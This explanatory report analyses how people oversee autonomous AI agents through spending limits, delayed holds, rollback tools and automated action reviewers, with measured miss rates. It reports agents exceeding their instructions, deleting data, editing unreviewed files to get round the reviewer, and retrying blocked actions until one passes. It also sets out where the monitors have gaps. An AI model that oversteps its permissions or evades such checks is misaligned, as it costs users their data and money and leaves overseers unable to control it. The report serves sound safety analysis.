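Limits set in advance, such as spending caps and prohibitions, work equally well at any hour and after any number of actions once software enforces them. Hsu and colleagues recommend lists of permitted and prohibited actions, caps on the size and frequency of transactions, and access that expires after a set time.

A cap on each payment does not limit the total an agent can spend. If the engineer caps each payment at $500, the weekend agent could still make 20 payments and spend $10,000. If she also caps the total at $2,000 a day, it can spend at most $4,000 over Saturday and Sunday, even if every payment is a mistake. She can work out that maximum on Friday without predicting which mistakes the agent will make.

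A limit fails when it differs from the one people think they set, as with the access token in the PocketOS accident. People can also set limits that are too loose, as Yan's experiment suggests.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), a philosophical paper, argues that watching every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns afterwards can be too late. It therefore argues that people should set out in advance a "normative agenda" that states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should respect, and when it must hand a decision back.

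One example is an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal makes sense, because the time is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group cares about supervising students but never thought to write that down. Even if the head had approved each refusal separately, they might not have noticed the problem.

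This approach is difficult mainly because people must foresee what the agent may do. Baum and colleagues accept that no list of rules can be complete, because a new fact can reverse the right answer. For example, the secretary may rightly decline unexpected requests from journalists, but not one from a long-standing research partner who is writing as a journalist. They want people to write down what rules they can, inspect what the agent did and revise the agenda repeatedly.

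This revision process suits the secretary better than the weekend migration, because the head of the group can apologise to the students and reschedule their meetings. If the engineer discovers a missing rule only after the agent has destroyed the customer records, the revised rule can protect only future databases. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda in simulations or isolated runs first, which is especially valuable when the real action is irreversible. They also say that companies should postpone high-risk uses if the available technology cannot both make an agent follow an agenda and let people inspect and change it.

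Their account of anticipatory oversight is theoretical, with no experiment to show that it works. They acknowledge that it demands regular attention from the person in charge, and that a company could produce impressive documents without controlling anything. Anticipatory oversight therefore moves some of the work to times when people are rested and available, but doesn't remove it.

An organisation can depend less on foresight by listing what the agent may do and blocking everything else. An action that nobody thought of then causes a delay or an approval request instead of a loss, but the agent can do less. According to Reid and colleagues, organisations often restrict agents to narrow, procedural tasks because their risk assessors cannot approve activities that nobody can list in advance. They raise the possibility of assessing each of the agent's plans instead, which would bring back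 some of the approval requests that the limits were meant to avoid.

A list of permitted actions also does not help when unexpected circumstances make a permitted action wrong. On Friday the engineer can allow the agent to delete `customers_old` once the two databases match. If a billing program she has never heard of still reads the old database once a month, the deletion will be a mistake even though it satisfies every rule she wrote.

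## When does delaying an action make it safer?

A hold can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw, because it gives them time to show before the action takes effect. Suppose the weekend agent blocks access to `customers_old` but keeps its contents for five weeks before the deletion becomes final. The billing program that reads the old database once a month will fail during those weeks, someone will investigate, and the engineer can restore access with no data lost. Asking her to approve the deletion on Friday would not have revealed the problem.

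A company can build such a delay in several ways, which differ in what people can notice before it is too late.

| Form of delay | Example from the weekend migration | What people can notice in time |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable deletion | Everyone loses access to the old database at once, but the company can restore it for five weeks | Anything that still needed the database stops working |
| Queue | The 40,000 emails wait in an outbox until Sunday noon | Only what someone finds by reading the outbox |
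| Staged change | The agent edits a copy of the settings files while the live ones stay the same | The finished result, before anyone relies on it |
| Veto window | The agent announces on Saturday that it will pay the supplier on Sunday unless someone objects | Only the announcement |

Dissanayake and colleagues found that people notice a mistake more readily when something visibly fails. A recoverable deletion causes such a failure, while a queued email causes no trouble until it goes out. The deletion's disadvantage is that the failure is real, and some customers may get their bills late.

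### What happens if nobody responds

Every hold needs a rule for what happens if no one responds. Under a veto window, the action goes ahead unless someone objects in time, while the opposite rule blocks it until someone confirms it.

Railway's 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes works like a veto window, because the deletion becomes permanent if nobody reverses it. If the weekend agent deletes a volume at 2 a.m. on Saturday, the period ends at 2 a.m. on Monday, seven hours before the engineer returns to her desk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system for coding agents that uses the opposite rule. An agent's changes stay in a separate area until the user adopts them. If the agent asks to open a protected file and nobody answers, YoloFS refuses the request.

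The better rule depends on which mistake would cost more. Let *p* be the probability that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *D* the cost of failing to carry out a harmless one. If the reviewer is away, letting the action proceed is better when

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*D*

For a deletion with a 0.5% chance of destroying records worth $200,000, the expected loss, *pL*, is $1,000. Keeping the database costs a few dollars in storage, so the deletion should not go ahead if no one responds. For a $10,000 payment with a 1% chance of being wrong, *pL* is $100. Paying late would cost the company a $2,000 discount, so the expected cost of holding the payment is $1,980 (99% of $2,000), and it should go through if no one responds.

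The rules also differ in the attention they require from the reviewer. If silence stops an action, she has to answer every harmless request, which brings back approval fatigue. She only has to respond to the harmful ones if silence lets an action proceed, although she still has to find them.

### How long a hold should last

A longer hold gives people more time to notice a mistake but also costs more. Suppose that someone is equally likely to notice a mistake in any hour of the hold, and that noticing takes τ hours on average. The chance that a mistake is still unnoticed after *T* hours is then e^(−*T*/τ), where e is about 2.718. If each hour of waiting costs *c*, the expected cost of the action is

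*pL* × e^(−*T*/τ) + *cT*

Waiting a little longer reduces the expected loss at a rate of (*pL*/τ) × e^(−*T*/τ) an hour and adds *c* an hour. The cost is lowest when these two rates are equal, which gives

*T* = τ × ln(*pL*/(*c*τ))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is zero or negative, the company should not wait at all.

A $10,000 payment with a 10% chance of being wrong has an expected loss, *pL*, of $1,000. If someone would notice the mistake after four hours on average and waiting costs $25 an hour, the best hold is 4 × ln(10), or about 9.2 hours. This hold reduces the expected loss to $100 and costs about $230 in waiting, so the total falls from $1,000 to about $330. If waiting costs $250 an hour, the logarithm is zero and no hold is worthwhile.

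The time it takes to notice has a less obvious effect.

| Average time to notice | Best hold | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.7 hours | $117 |
| 4 hours | 9.2 hours | $330 |
| 15 hours | 14.7 hours | $743 |
| 30 hours | 8.6 hours | $966 |
| 40 hours or more | No hold | $1,000 |

A longer hold can compensate for people being slow to notice a problem, but only up to a point. Once the average time to notice, τ, exceeds about 15 hours, the best hold gets shorter as τ increases, because each hour of waiting catches too few problems to justify its cost. If nobody looks, τ is infinite and the hold only delays the action. The company would gain more by getting someone to look sooner. Adding a second person would halve the average from four hours to two and cut the expected cost from $330 to $200, provided that both people check independently and neither assumes the other is doing it.

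Holds are especially worthwhile for deletions, because storing the data during the wait costs little. If storage costs five cents an hour and the other figures stay the same, the best hold is about 34 hours and the total cost is $1.90.

The formula is least reliable at weekends, because it assumes a steady chance that someone notices a mistake, and there may be no chance from Friday evening to Monday morning. A company can deal with this by counting only working hours towards a hold. The formula also assumes that people eventually notice every mistake. For the monthly billing program, the chance of noticing depends on the calendar, since a five-week hold is certain to include a billing run but a one-week hold probably won't. The formula also leaves out other useful news that may arrive during the wait, such as a court's request for an old archive.

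*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which analysed public reports of failures and attacks, gives some evidence on how quickly people notice harm. Where the reports showed whether the user was aware of the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The unaware users were mostly victims of silent password theft in demonstrations by security researchers. If 8% of mistakes were never noticed, no hold could reduce the $1,000 expected loss below $80.

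These figures probably overstate how well holds work. People rarely report harm they haven't noticed, and the users who noticed immediately were looking at damage that had already happened, whereas an email waiting in an outbox has not yet done any damage for them to notice.

### Holding suspicious payments

Since October 30, 2024, UK banks have been able to hold payments they suspect are fraudulent. The government introduced the power to fight authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending the money themselves. Until then, a bank could warn its customer but generally had to carry out a valid order, as *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (Evans and Patel, 2024) explains. The delay gives the customer time to reconsider and cancel.

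According to FIN.'s *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024), a bank can delay a payment only if, by the end of the day after the order, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by a third party. It may then wait up to three more days, but only for as long as it needs to decide whether to make the payment. A draft of *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* makes the bank liable for interest and charges that the delay causes, whether or not it eventually makes the payment. This liability gives the bank a reason to keep delays short.

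The formula favours holding only suspicious payments. The $10,000 payment in the example is not worth holding at all if it has a 1% chance of being wrong, but a hold of 9.2 hours is worthwhile if something about the payment raises that chance to 10%. A bank that held every payment for that long would mostly delay honest customers.

It is hard to tell how much money the holds have saved. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of APP scams over the UK's instant payment system was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. But a requirement for banks to reimburse victims took effect in the same month, and the evaluation covered that requirement and the publication of banks' fraud figures, not the payment-delay rule. The holds may have contributed to the fall, but the evaluation can't show by how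 much.

A short hold can't rely on victims to report a scam in time. The same evaluation found that about 15% of APP scams take more than six months to report, because people often don't realise they have been cheated. A hold of a few days can therefore stop a scam only if the bank finds a reason for suspicion that the customer has missed, or persuades the customer to think again. Late reporting also affects the national figures. Losses in the industry's count rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, as Seers reported for Reuters, but that count uses the date when banks closed the claims, so it includes scams from before the new rules.

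The UK rule would only partly protect the weekend migration. The bank could have grounds to hold the payment if a criminal's fake invoice had deceived the agent. But if the agent paid the right supplier ten times too much, there would be no fraud, and the company would need its own hold.

### Time locks on blockchains

Blockchains, which are shared transaction records that no single organisation controls, provide some of the clearest examples of veto windows because their transactions are usually final. OpenZeppelin, which publishes widely used code for these systems, offers a time lock that delays every action by a system's administrators. OpenZeppelin says the delay gives the team time to detect and respond to an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account, and lets users who dislike a coming change withdraw their money before it takes effect.

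Other systems treat a claimed result, such as an amount that someone may withdraw, as provisional during a challenge period. If a challenger proves the claim wrong before the deadline, the system rejects it. One competent observer is enough to stop a false claim, but without one, the claim becomes final at the deadline.

In April 2022, a delay failed to protect Beanstalk, a digital currency system whose users voted on changes. Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* describes how an attacker submitted one proposal to transfer the system's funds to themselves and another to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. Beanstalk's emergency procedure allowed a proposal to be carried out after one day. When the day was over, the attacker briefly borrowed more than $1 billion, used it to obtain over two-thirds of the votes, and carried out both proposals. The theft came to $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million,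 according to Halborn's *Explained*.

Anyone could have read the malicious proposal during the 24-hour wait before the vote, but it took effect as soon as it passed. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* lists the checks that the proposal had to pass, including that wait and a vote of at least two-thirds in favour. The attacker could meet the first by waiting and the second by borrowing at the last moment. A delay after the vote would have given users a chance to withdraw their money once they saw that the proposal had passed.

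An agent's hold can have the same weakness. If the agent announces on Friday that it will "remove unused databases" on Sunday, but doesn't choose the databases until Sunday, nobody can check its choice during the two days of waiting. The hold should start only when the exact command is fixed.

A hold is also useless if the agent can shorten it. *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem* describes a flaw in OpenZeppelin's time lock that let anyone with permission to trigger scheduled actions become an administrator and set the delay to zero. Some teams could have left that permission open to everyone. Similarly, an agent whose access token lets it empty the recycle bin can make recoverable deletions permanent. YoloFS avoids this problem by preventing the agent from adopting its own changes or altering the rules on which files it may open.

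Beanstalk is a single failure, so it doesn't show how often time locks work. Successes are harder to count, because an attacker deterred by a time lock may never try.

### Software that undoes or holds an agent's actions

In 2024, Patil, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *GoEX* that people judge an agent's results instead of approving its commands beforehand. They argued that this works if the user can undo the results, because results are easier to check than code. Their software paired each action with one to reverse it, supplied by either a developer or a language model. For databases and files, it could test a model's suggested reversal on a small copy first.

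GoEX could also group changes into a database transaction, which the database can cancel as a whole, and leave it open until the user accepted them. This makes cancelling reliable, but other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. For actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email, GoEX could only limit the damage by restricting what the agent could access. The paper described a design and did not report tests of how well it worked.

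Later systems developed the idea of reversing actions. *SagaLLM* (2025) records what each step depended on, so that when a plan fails it can run compensating actions in a suitable order, such as cancelling a hotel after a flight falls through. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) reports that SagaLLM's code failed when run for comparison and needed modification. Tools for reversing actions are still rare in research on agents that keep information over long periods. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works included some way to roll back changes, and fewer still could undo an effect on the outside world.

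Even a standard undo command can fail in unusual circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi tested a command that normally reverses a saved change in Git, the most common system for tracking versions of code. It did not fully restore the earlier state when the change was made in the middle of combining two versions.

Holding an irreversible action avoids the need to undo it. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built *Atomix*, a system that carries out reversible steps immediately but holds emails and transfers until the whole piece of work is ready to become final, rather than for a set time. Atomix tells the agent that the email is queued, and the agent carries on. The team tested it on 500 attempts to send an email that should not have gone out, for reasons such as a failed step, a timeout or a check that vetoed the work.

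| Protection | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| Reverse the completed steps afterwards | 400 |
| Return to a saved state and try again | 200 |
| Hold the email until the work is final (Atomix) | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 |

All the methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques also stopped every wrong email, but required more programming for each tool. This is strong evidence that holding an email works better than apologizing afterwards when the software receives a signal in time that something is wrong. In each of these trials, though, some event triggered the cancellation. If the weekend agent finished normally but had written the wrong instructions to customers, Atomix would send the email unless someone had added a check of its contents. The last row also shows that the results depend heavily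 on labelling actions correctly, which people and models find difficult.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) added such checks in *Cordon*, which examines the whole task before anything becomes final. In their main example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon keeps the agent's file changes in a separate copy and its messages in an outbox, records which results each change or message came from, and then decides whether to release everything. If a person refuses or doesn't answer in time, it discards the changes.

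The researchers tested Cordon on 45 tasks in which an unprotected agent carried out a harmful action. Cordon stopped all 45 actions, while versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, noticed five only afterwards and missed 26. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of danger that Cordon looks for, so it would probably miss some harmful actions in ordinary work. The test still supports their main point, that a check at the end of a task can use evidence that a check on each command doesn't have.

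Agents can also use the delay to correct themselves. In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on 11 routine jobs in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. For example, a command to format code also deleted documents. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten jobs and asked the user first in the other.

With YoloFS, the agent saw a list of changed files after each command and could return to an earlier state. It noticed and undid the damage in eight jobs without being told to look for any. In the other three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the job. In one of these, a command copied a program's source files to a new place and then deleted the originals. The live files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes. The researchers did not test whether users would, and a person who approves requests by habit might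 accept a list of changed files the same way.

YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often. Because file changes are easy to cancel, YoloFS asks permission mainly for actions the user can't undo, such as letting the agent read a secret.

### Emergencies and the cost of waiting

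In an emergency, a hold can do more harm than the mistake it guards against. If intruders are copying customer records, an agent that waits nine hours before shutting them out gives them nine more hours to copy. The formula sets the best hold at zero when each hour of delay does a lot of harm, but someone has to recognise the emergency when it happens.

Exempting emergencies from the delay creates a new weakness, since an attacker or a confused agent can declare one. The Beanstalk attacker used the emergency procedure. It is safer to exempt specific actions that limit damage and are easy to reverse, such as blocking a user's access or pausing a program. The agent can then shut out an intruder immediately, while deletions and payments still wait.

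Waiting causes problems in ordinary times too. *FG24/6*, by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that some respondents to an FCA consultation worried that the new power would delay legitimate payments. In Finextra's *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud*, Jack Kerr of the security company Appdome warns that freezing an account can disrupt essential payments such as mortgages. Kerr recommends automatic, real-time fraud detection, which would reduce false alarms only if it were accurate. Frontier Economics found that stronger fraud controls had caused some extra delay and disruption, mainly for riskier payments and customers, but this finding also concerns the reimbursement policy, not the holds.

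Compensation for interest and late fees covers only part of the harm when, for example, a family loses a house because the deposit arrived three days late. For a payment with a fixed deadline, the company can avoid most of the harm from delay by having the agent queue the payment early. If the supplier must have the money by Sunday, the agent can schedule the payment on Thursday, which gives the engineer all of Friday to cancel it.

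### Later work that depends on a cancelled action

During a hold, other people and agents may treat the action as final. Patil and colleagues warned that when feedback arrives late, more work may already depend on the mistake. Suppose the agent changes the format of customer records on Friday and the company can reverse the change until Monday. By then, staff may have entered 300 orders in the new format. Reversing the change could destroy those orders, as happened to later edits in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments. The harm from cancelling therefore grows during the hold, which the formula doesn't account for.

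Keeping the change separate until it is final prevents this, because others can't build on a change they can't see. But separate copies can conflict. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a file system in which several agents each work on their own branch, a private version of the same files. When one branch becomes final, the file system invalidates the others. This avoids mixing incompatible changes, but it throws away the other agents' work.

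Changes outside the company are harder to keep separate. Atomix books a hotel room immediately and cancels the booking if the plan fails. In the meantime, the hotel sees the booking and may turn away another guest. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this drawback so that Atomix can work with ordinary booking services.

The world can also change while an action waits, so a command that was right on Friday may be wrong by Sunday. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem and gives the example of an agent that plans to put a saved copy of some data into use after reading that it has passed its tests. While the agent prepares to act, someone may add a harmless note to the copy's record, or the copy may fail a new test. Either event changes the record's version number, so software that stops the agent whenever the number changes will block safe actions as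 well as dangerous ones.

A better check repeats the test that justified the action. In the weekend migration, the script that compared the two databases on Friday should compare them again just before the hold ends. If a colleague added a customer to the old database on Saturday, the records will no longer match, and the script should cancel the deletion. If the colleague only read a record, the deletion can go ahead.

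## Can an automated reviewer replace the person?

In Anthropic's tester experiment, an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. This difference is a strong argument for replacing the person, but every planted command was clearly dangerous. A command such as `DROP DATABASE customers_old` is dangerous only if the engineer didn't want the database deleted or if the new copy is incomplete. An automated reviewer has to judge both conditions from the evidence its designers let it see.

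### How Claude Code's reviewer works

Suppose the weekend agent runs in Claude Code's auto mode. Many of its actions never reach the reviewer, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written to allow, forbid or ask about particular commands. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review, because the user can usually see and undo such edits through version control. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewer.

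A rule that allows every Python command allows almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or send data. Claude Code ignores such broad rules while auto mode is on; otherwise, many users would bypass the reviewer without realising it. According to Anthropic, 48% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that broad in June 2026.

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to block when in doubt and gives a one-word answer. If it doesn't object, the action runs. Otherwise, it looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few go through the slower second stage.

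The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not mislead the reviewer, for example by claiming that the user had approved something earlier. It removed the outputs because a file or web page can contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding both made the reviewer worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

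Hiding the outputs also hides useful facts. If a script has just found that 300 customers are missing from the new database, the reviewer won't see that result. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and tells the reviewer the result.

By November 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation, the default rules also blocked a forced deletion if its target was a variable whose value the reviewer could not look up. The agent can retry with the actual path in the command. This rule addresses the kind of uncertainty behind the `$HOME` deletions in July, although those happened in OpenAI's product.

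When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a scheduled overnight run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent keeps working. In March, Claude Code would have ended such a run.

### What the March 2026 tests found

Anthropic tested the reviewer on real actions by its employees' agents, on real cases where an agent exceeded its instructions, and on invented attempts to send data out.

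| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Excessive actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and one in a thousand is dangerous. The first stage alone would block about 93 dangerous actions and 8,500 harmless ones. Both stages together would block 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones. If a person then reviewed these blocked actions, about one in six would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand among all the agent's actions.

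The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program), and the agent overwrites the project's recorded history, which the user never mentioned. The engineer's instruction to "retire the old database" is similarly ambiguous, because she may have meant only that people should stop using it.

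Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Under its November documentation, to approve an action, the user must name both it and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action. Anthropic's later tests used different cases, so they don't show how much these rules have helped.

Users can also forbid things in conversation, for example by telling the agent to wait for a review before it deploys a program. The reviewer enforces such an instruction only while the message remains in the conversation. In a long session, such as one that runs all weekend, Claude Code may shorten the conversation and lose the instruction, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

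### The comparison of flagged sessions

In May and June 2026, Anthropic compared real sessions that used the automated reviewer ("auto mode") with ones that used manual approval. It took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

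The gap appeared at every level of severity, and this is better evidence about real work than the tester experiment. But nobody assigned users to a mode at random, and people may choose manual approval because their work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production*, which Vorwerck (2026) published for Anthropic, reports interviews with customers, some of whom do this. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, switches auto mode off when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both checks worked equally well. A bias in the other direction is also possible, because users leave the agent alone for longer in auto mode, which gives it more time to do damage.

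Comparing only flagged sessions can also make one mode look safer when both had the same amount of harm. Suppose each mode had one seriously harmful session, but the safety systems flagged 16 manual sessions and 42 in auto mode, perhaps because they detected attempts that the reviewer had blocked. The harmful shares of flagged sessions would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic reported. Anthropic doesn't give the figures for harm across all sessions that would be needed to rule this out. A randomised trial would assign similar users to each mode and count the harm in all their sessions.

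### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can change only certain files and can't use the network. Its automated reviewer judges only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, compared with 720 requests to the user under manual approval.

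Codex's automated reviewer does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox, even when they cause damage there. If the folder that Codex may edit holds the only copy of the customer records, Codex can delete them without a review.

For the actions it judges, Codex's reviewer has more evidence than Anthropic's. OpenAI shows it the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, leaving out only the agent's private reasoning. It could read the report of 300 missing customers, but a misleading explanation or hostile text could also reach it. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, interrupt the agent. The user can approve a refused action for one more attempt, but the reviewer judges it again and may still refuse.

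The reviewer missed 9.7% of invented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Anthropic's 17% came from real cases, so the two figures aren't comparable. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. This is a weak test of false alarms because people often approve requests without reading them, so some of the reviewer's refusals may have been right.

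*Harness Engineering* (2026), an outside study of Codex's source code, reports that the software refuses an action if the reviewer takes too long or gives an unreadable answer. The reviewer also needs limits of its own. *AuthorityLens* (2026), another outside study, examined the code as it stood in August and found that the reviewer can change the state of the shell and databases, although OpenAI describes its checks as read-only.

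Automated reviewers from Anthropic and OpenAI stopped most attacks in tests with simulated attackers, but neither team claims that its reviewer guarantees safety.

### What independent tests found

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Code's reviewer could tell exactly what the user had allowed, which is the kind of question that is hardest for it. They wrote 128 requests such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", and placed the right target among similar ones that the agent had no permission to touch. The agent attempted 142 actions beyond its permission, and 115 of them (81%) went ahead.

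Nearly half of those 115 never reached the reviewer. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored items, it often edited the file that listed them, and Claude Code doesn't review edits inside the project folder. The reviewer missed 70% of the bad actions it did judge and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues point out that these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made every request close to the boundary. The miss rate therefore depends heavily on the tasks in the test. Making the request more specific had no clear effect. 81% of the bad actions went ahead with the most explicit wording, 73% with the next most explicit and 88% with the vaguest.

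A reviewer may also be unable to judge a command from its text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built 102 pairs of tasks, with the same user request and the same command in both tasks of a pair. The program that the command started did what its name suggested, but in one of the two tasks it also deleted or overwrote a file. Claude Code's auto mode let harm through in 63% of these dangerous tasks. The agent and reviewer models came from other companies, so the result tests auto mode's design more than the reviewer that Anthropic's customers use.

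Wu and colleagues then replaced the built-in reviewer with their own system, Caper, but kept the same models. Caper first runs each command in an isolated container with no network access and records what happens. A reviewer sees a short report of the effects and decides whether to keep or discard them. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 63% to 7%. In one example, a command called `make migrate` also dropped three tables from a database. The command looked like what the user had requested, but the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and Caper blocked it.

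Seeing the effects also reduced false alarms. In a separate test outside Claude Code, the same reviewer blocked the command in 62% of the harmless tasks without the report and in 1% with it. Caper works only for effects that stay inside the container, so it could test the database deletion on a copy but not the payment or the emails. The copy must also behave like the real system, and a copy of the engineer's billing program might not.

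*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many unnecessary actions a safeguard would allow if an agent tried them. Each action was weighted by its potential harm, so an irreversible payment counted 27 times as much as an unneeded look at a file. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total, while four research systems allowed 8% to 11%. But auto mode refused at most eight of 316 legitimate actions, while the other systems refused between 17 and 102.

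The same study found that about 4% to 5% of auto mode's verdicts changed when the researchers repeated identical tests, so an agent that retries a blocked action may get through by chance. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 43% of the time. The verdicts were more stable than that, but the possibility of a lucky retry is a good reason to call a person after repeated blocks.

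None of these three studies measured Codex's reviewer. Wu and colleagues left it out because it doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, where most of the harm in their tests would have happened.

### What two checks achieve together

If an automated reviewer and a person make mistakes independently, the share of dangerous actions that gets past both is the product of their miss rates. In the tester experiment, the program missed 11.0% of the commands and people missed 86.4%, so the product is

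0.110 × 0.864 ≈ 9.5%

The program missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and people caught only six of those, leaving 110 that both missed. If their errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16, leaving about 100. Chance alone would produce a catch that low less than 1% of the time, so some of the commands were probably hard for both.

The result also depends on who has the last word. The counts from the experiment give the outcome for four arrangements.

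| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| The person decides alone | 143 |
| The program decides alone | 937 |
| Either one can block a command | 943 |
| The program sends the commands it would block to the person, who decides | 137 |

The last arrangement does slightly worse than the person alone, because people approved 800 of the 937 commands that the program would have blocked. The testers did not know that the program would have blocked them. A warning would probably have made them more careful, but they would have had to be much more careful to match the program. This supports Claude Code's practice of sending a blocked action back to the agent first. Users cannot authorize some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, by approving them in the conversation. They have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

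A second program doesn't necessarily help more than a person. Two programs that each miss 11% of dangerous commands would together miss 1.2% if their errors were independent, but still 11% if they missed the same commands. Errors tend to coincide when both checks use the same evidence. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a different company's model could not distinguish a safe command from a dangerous one with identical text, so adding more such reviewers would have helped little. A report of what the command does gives the second check information that the first lacked.

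The agent and its reviewer can also make the same error because they are the same model, as they were in Ji and colleagues' tests. If the agent reads "retire the old database" as permission to delete it, a reviewer that learned from the same text may well read it the same way. Hiding the agent's explanation keeps its reasoning from the reviewer, but the reviewer can still make the same mistake on its own. The size of this effect is unclear because none of these studies varied only the reviewer's model family.

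### The case for and against

The best argument for the automated reviewer is that most people don't review carefully, and many have switched the checks off. For those users, almost any competent reviewer is an improvement. An automated reviewer is also available at any hour. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m., it worked until 5 a.m., and he found three proposed changes in the morning. Anthropic chose the customers in Vorwerck's article, so their satisfaction is weak evidence, but constant availability is an advantage over any single person.

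Agents may do more when nobody has to approve their actions, which could cancel some of the benefit. The testers let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the program did, so agents would have to attempt about eight times as many under the program to cancel all of it. That seems unlikely from the available figures. Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, but business customers who adopted auto mode complete only about 25% more code changes.

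A stronger objection is that the person knows things the reviewer can't. The engineer knows whether "retire" meant "delete", and she may remember a customer who still uses the old system. When Sharma and colleagues put an unnecessary action into the user's own message, auto mode allowed it every time. That is reasonable, since the user had asked for it, but the reviewer's decisions can be no better than its interpretation of what the user wants.

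Agents that stop to ask also seem to exceed their instructions less. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu and Zhang, 2026) tested four products on 500 harmless tasks. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI took actions beyond the task in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, went beyond the task in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. The products differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap, and the study did not test whether a tired user would have given good answers.

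A gap in the default automated reviewer also affects every customer whose agent takes the same path, whereas an engineer who misreads a command harms only one company. The companies can close such a gap for all customers at once, but they have to find it first. Both companies are testing their own products, and Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on attacks. The later studies by Wu and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues provide some independent evidence, which is less favourable than Anthropic's own.

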